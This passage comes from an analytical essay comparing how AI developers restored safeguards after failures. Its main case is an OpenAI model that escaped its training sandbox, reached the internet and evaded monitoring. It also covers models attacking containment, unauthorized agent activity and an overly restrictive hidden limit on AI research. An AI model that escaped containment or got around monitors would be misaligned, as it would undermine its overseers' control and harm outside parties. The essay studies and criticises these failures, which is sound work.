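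Zinner also points out that OpenAI's summary of its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The summary did not cover what should happen after detection, although the full document may have. Eight days after the failure, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover operating practices and incident investigation as well as technical safeguards.

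OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models that involved tools. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped. Training had already correctly penalized that behavior and the model did it anyway, so adding a penalty would not have fixed the problem. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report.

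This time OpenAI restored isolation in a much stricter form, by training its frontier models with no internet access. It also had its strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists the findings, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks meant to be separate. These findings justified the exercise, but they also show that the environment still had serious weaknesses after the August repairs.

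OpenAI published that account on 23 October, three weeks after the restart, so the public could examine the evidence only after the decision had taken effect. The day before, METR had reported finding several new vulnerabilities in a trial where it tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). METR had tested the system as it stood on 21 July, before the August changes, so the results show what OpenAI needed to fix but not whether OpenAI had fixed it.

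In November OpenAI turned these measures into standing rules. Training takes place offline, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI had introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs, on 9 November.

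Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but it counts only the time after someone gives the order. In September, most of the delay came earlier, while staff worked out whether to give it. The automatic stop is therefore the more important of the two rules, and it is the one that failed. A reviewer should ask how often OpenAI tests it.

### How the reinstatements compare

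| Case | Time to restore | What came back | Outside checking | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's image tools | First limits 8 days after interest surged; wider ones after 14 | A block on sexualized edits of real people by the Grok account | Journalists, researchers and regulators | Mostly on the account; not in the separate chatbot in January |
| OpenAI's research controls | New monitoring announced 30 days after the July alert | Required monitoring, then training without internet access | METR and Redwood Research | The monitor caught September's escape; isolation and the automatic stop failed |
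| Uber's test cars | Nine months | Volvo's braking system and the second operator | NTSB investigation | Early evidence came only from slow driving on a short loop |
| GPT-4o | Rollback began four days after launch | The earlier version, then stricter launch rules | None announced | The rule on deception helped block GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 |
| Replit's agent | Days | Separate development and live databases | None announced | Not known |

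The length of each delay depends on which event it is measured from. X acted about a week after the surge in requests, but its safety teams had been warning managers for months. OpenAI began stopping its tests on the day of the July alert, though one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet in late May. Both companies took longer to accept that there was a failure than to respond to it.

X also restored less than OpenAI did. Its main restriction applied to only one way of reaching Grok, so users could switch to another. OpenAI based its monitoring on what a model can do, so the monitoring also covers tests that nobody has designed yet. Even a broad rule can fail if someone configures one detector to skip an environment, as happened in September.

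Outsiders could check Grok more easily than OpenAI's training environment because anyone could use Grok. Reuters didn't need xAI's permission to find that the chatbot still complied. Outsiders can learn whether the safeguards in OpenAI's environment hold only if the company lets them test it or tells them. KSL reports that OpenAI informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which suggests that its review uncovered many incidents besides the Hugging Face attack.

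These records are too short to establish whether the latest safeguards work. OpenAI has trained without internet access only since October, and two months without a reported escape would be weak evidence because the models are still improving.

### When the restored safeguard is too strict

A developer has good reason to be strict just after a public failure, but some of the new restrictions will block useful work. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. Many research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and the company moved safety research first because the delays affected it too.

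In June 2026, Anthropic answered one complaint about strictness without removing any protection. AI researchers had objected to Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development work. Hiding the limit was a separate choice from having one, so the company quickly made it visible to let users report cases where it got in the way of legitimate research.

The export controls that month came after Amazon found a way around the same model's protections. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore too strict for some legitimate users and too weak against a determined attacker. Loosening every safeguard would have helped the researchers but made attacks easier, while tightening them all would have made attacks harder but restricted the researchers further. A developer has to find out which safeguard is causing the complaints and adjust only that one.

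Microsoft did something similar when it began raising Bing's limit on conversation length. It could watch how the chatbot behaved at each new length and lower the limit again if necessary.

Loosening a restored safeguard is a new exemption claim and needs the same evidence as the first one. The developer now has better evidence to draw on, because it knows of at least one failure the safeguard must prevent and has a record of the legitimate work the safeguard has blocked. It is also more tempted to relax the safeguard gradually, as memories of the failure fade and legitimate work continues to be blocked.

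A developer that restores a safeguard is less likely to drop it again too soon if it sets the conditions for removing it while people still remember the failure. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI will keep its frontier models offline during training until it believes its safeguards are good enough, so the decision will depend on the company's judgment at the time. A firmer condition might be that, for three months, attacking agents with as much computing power as the training run find no new route to the internet, and every unannounced drill stops a run within a minute. These figures are invented, and OpenAI might reasonably choose others. If OpenAI published its conditions now, outsiders could later tell whether it had met them or changed them.
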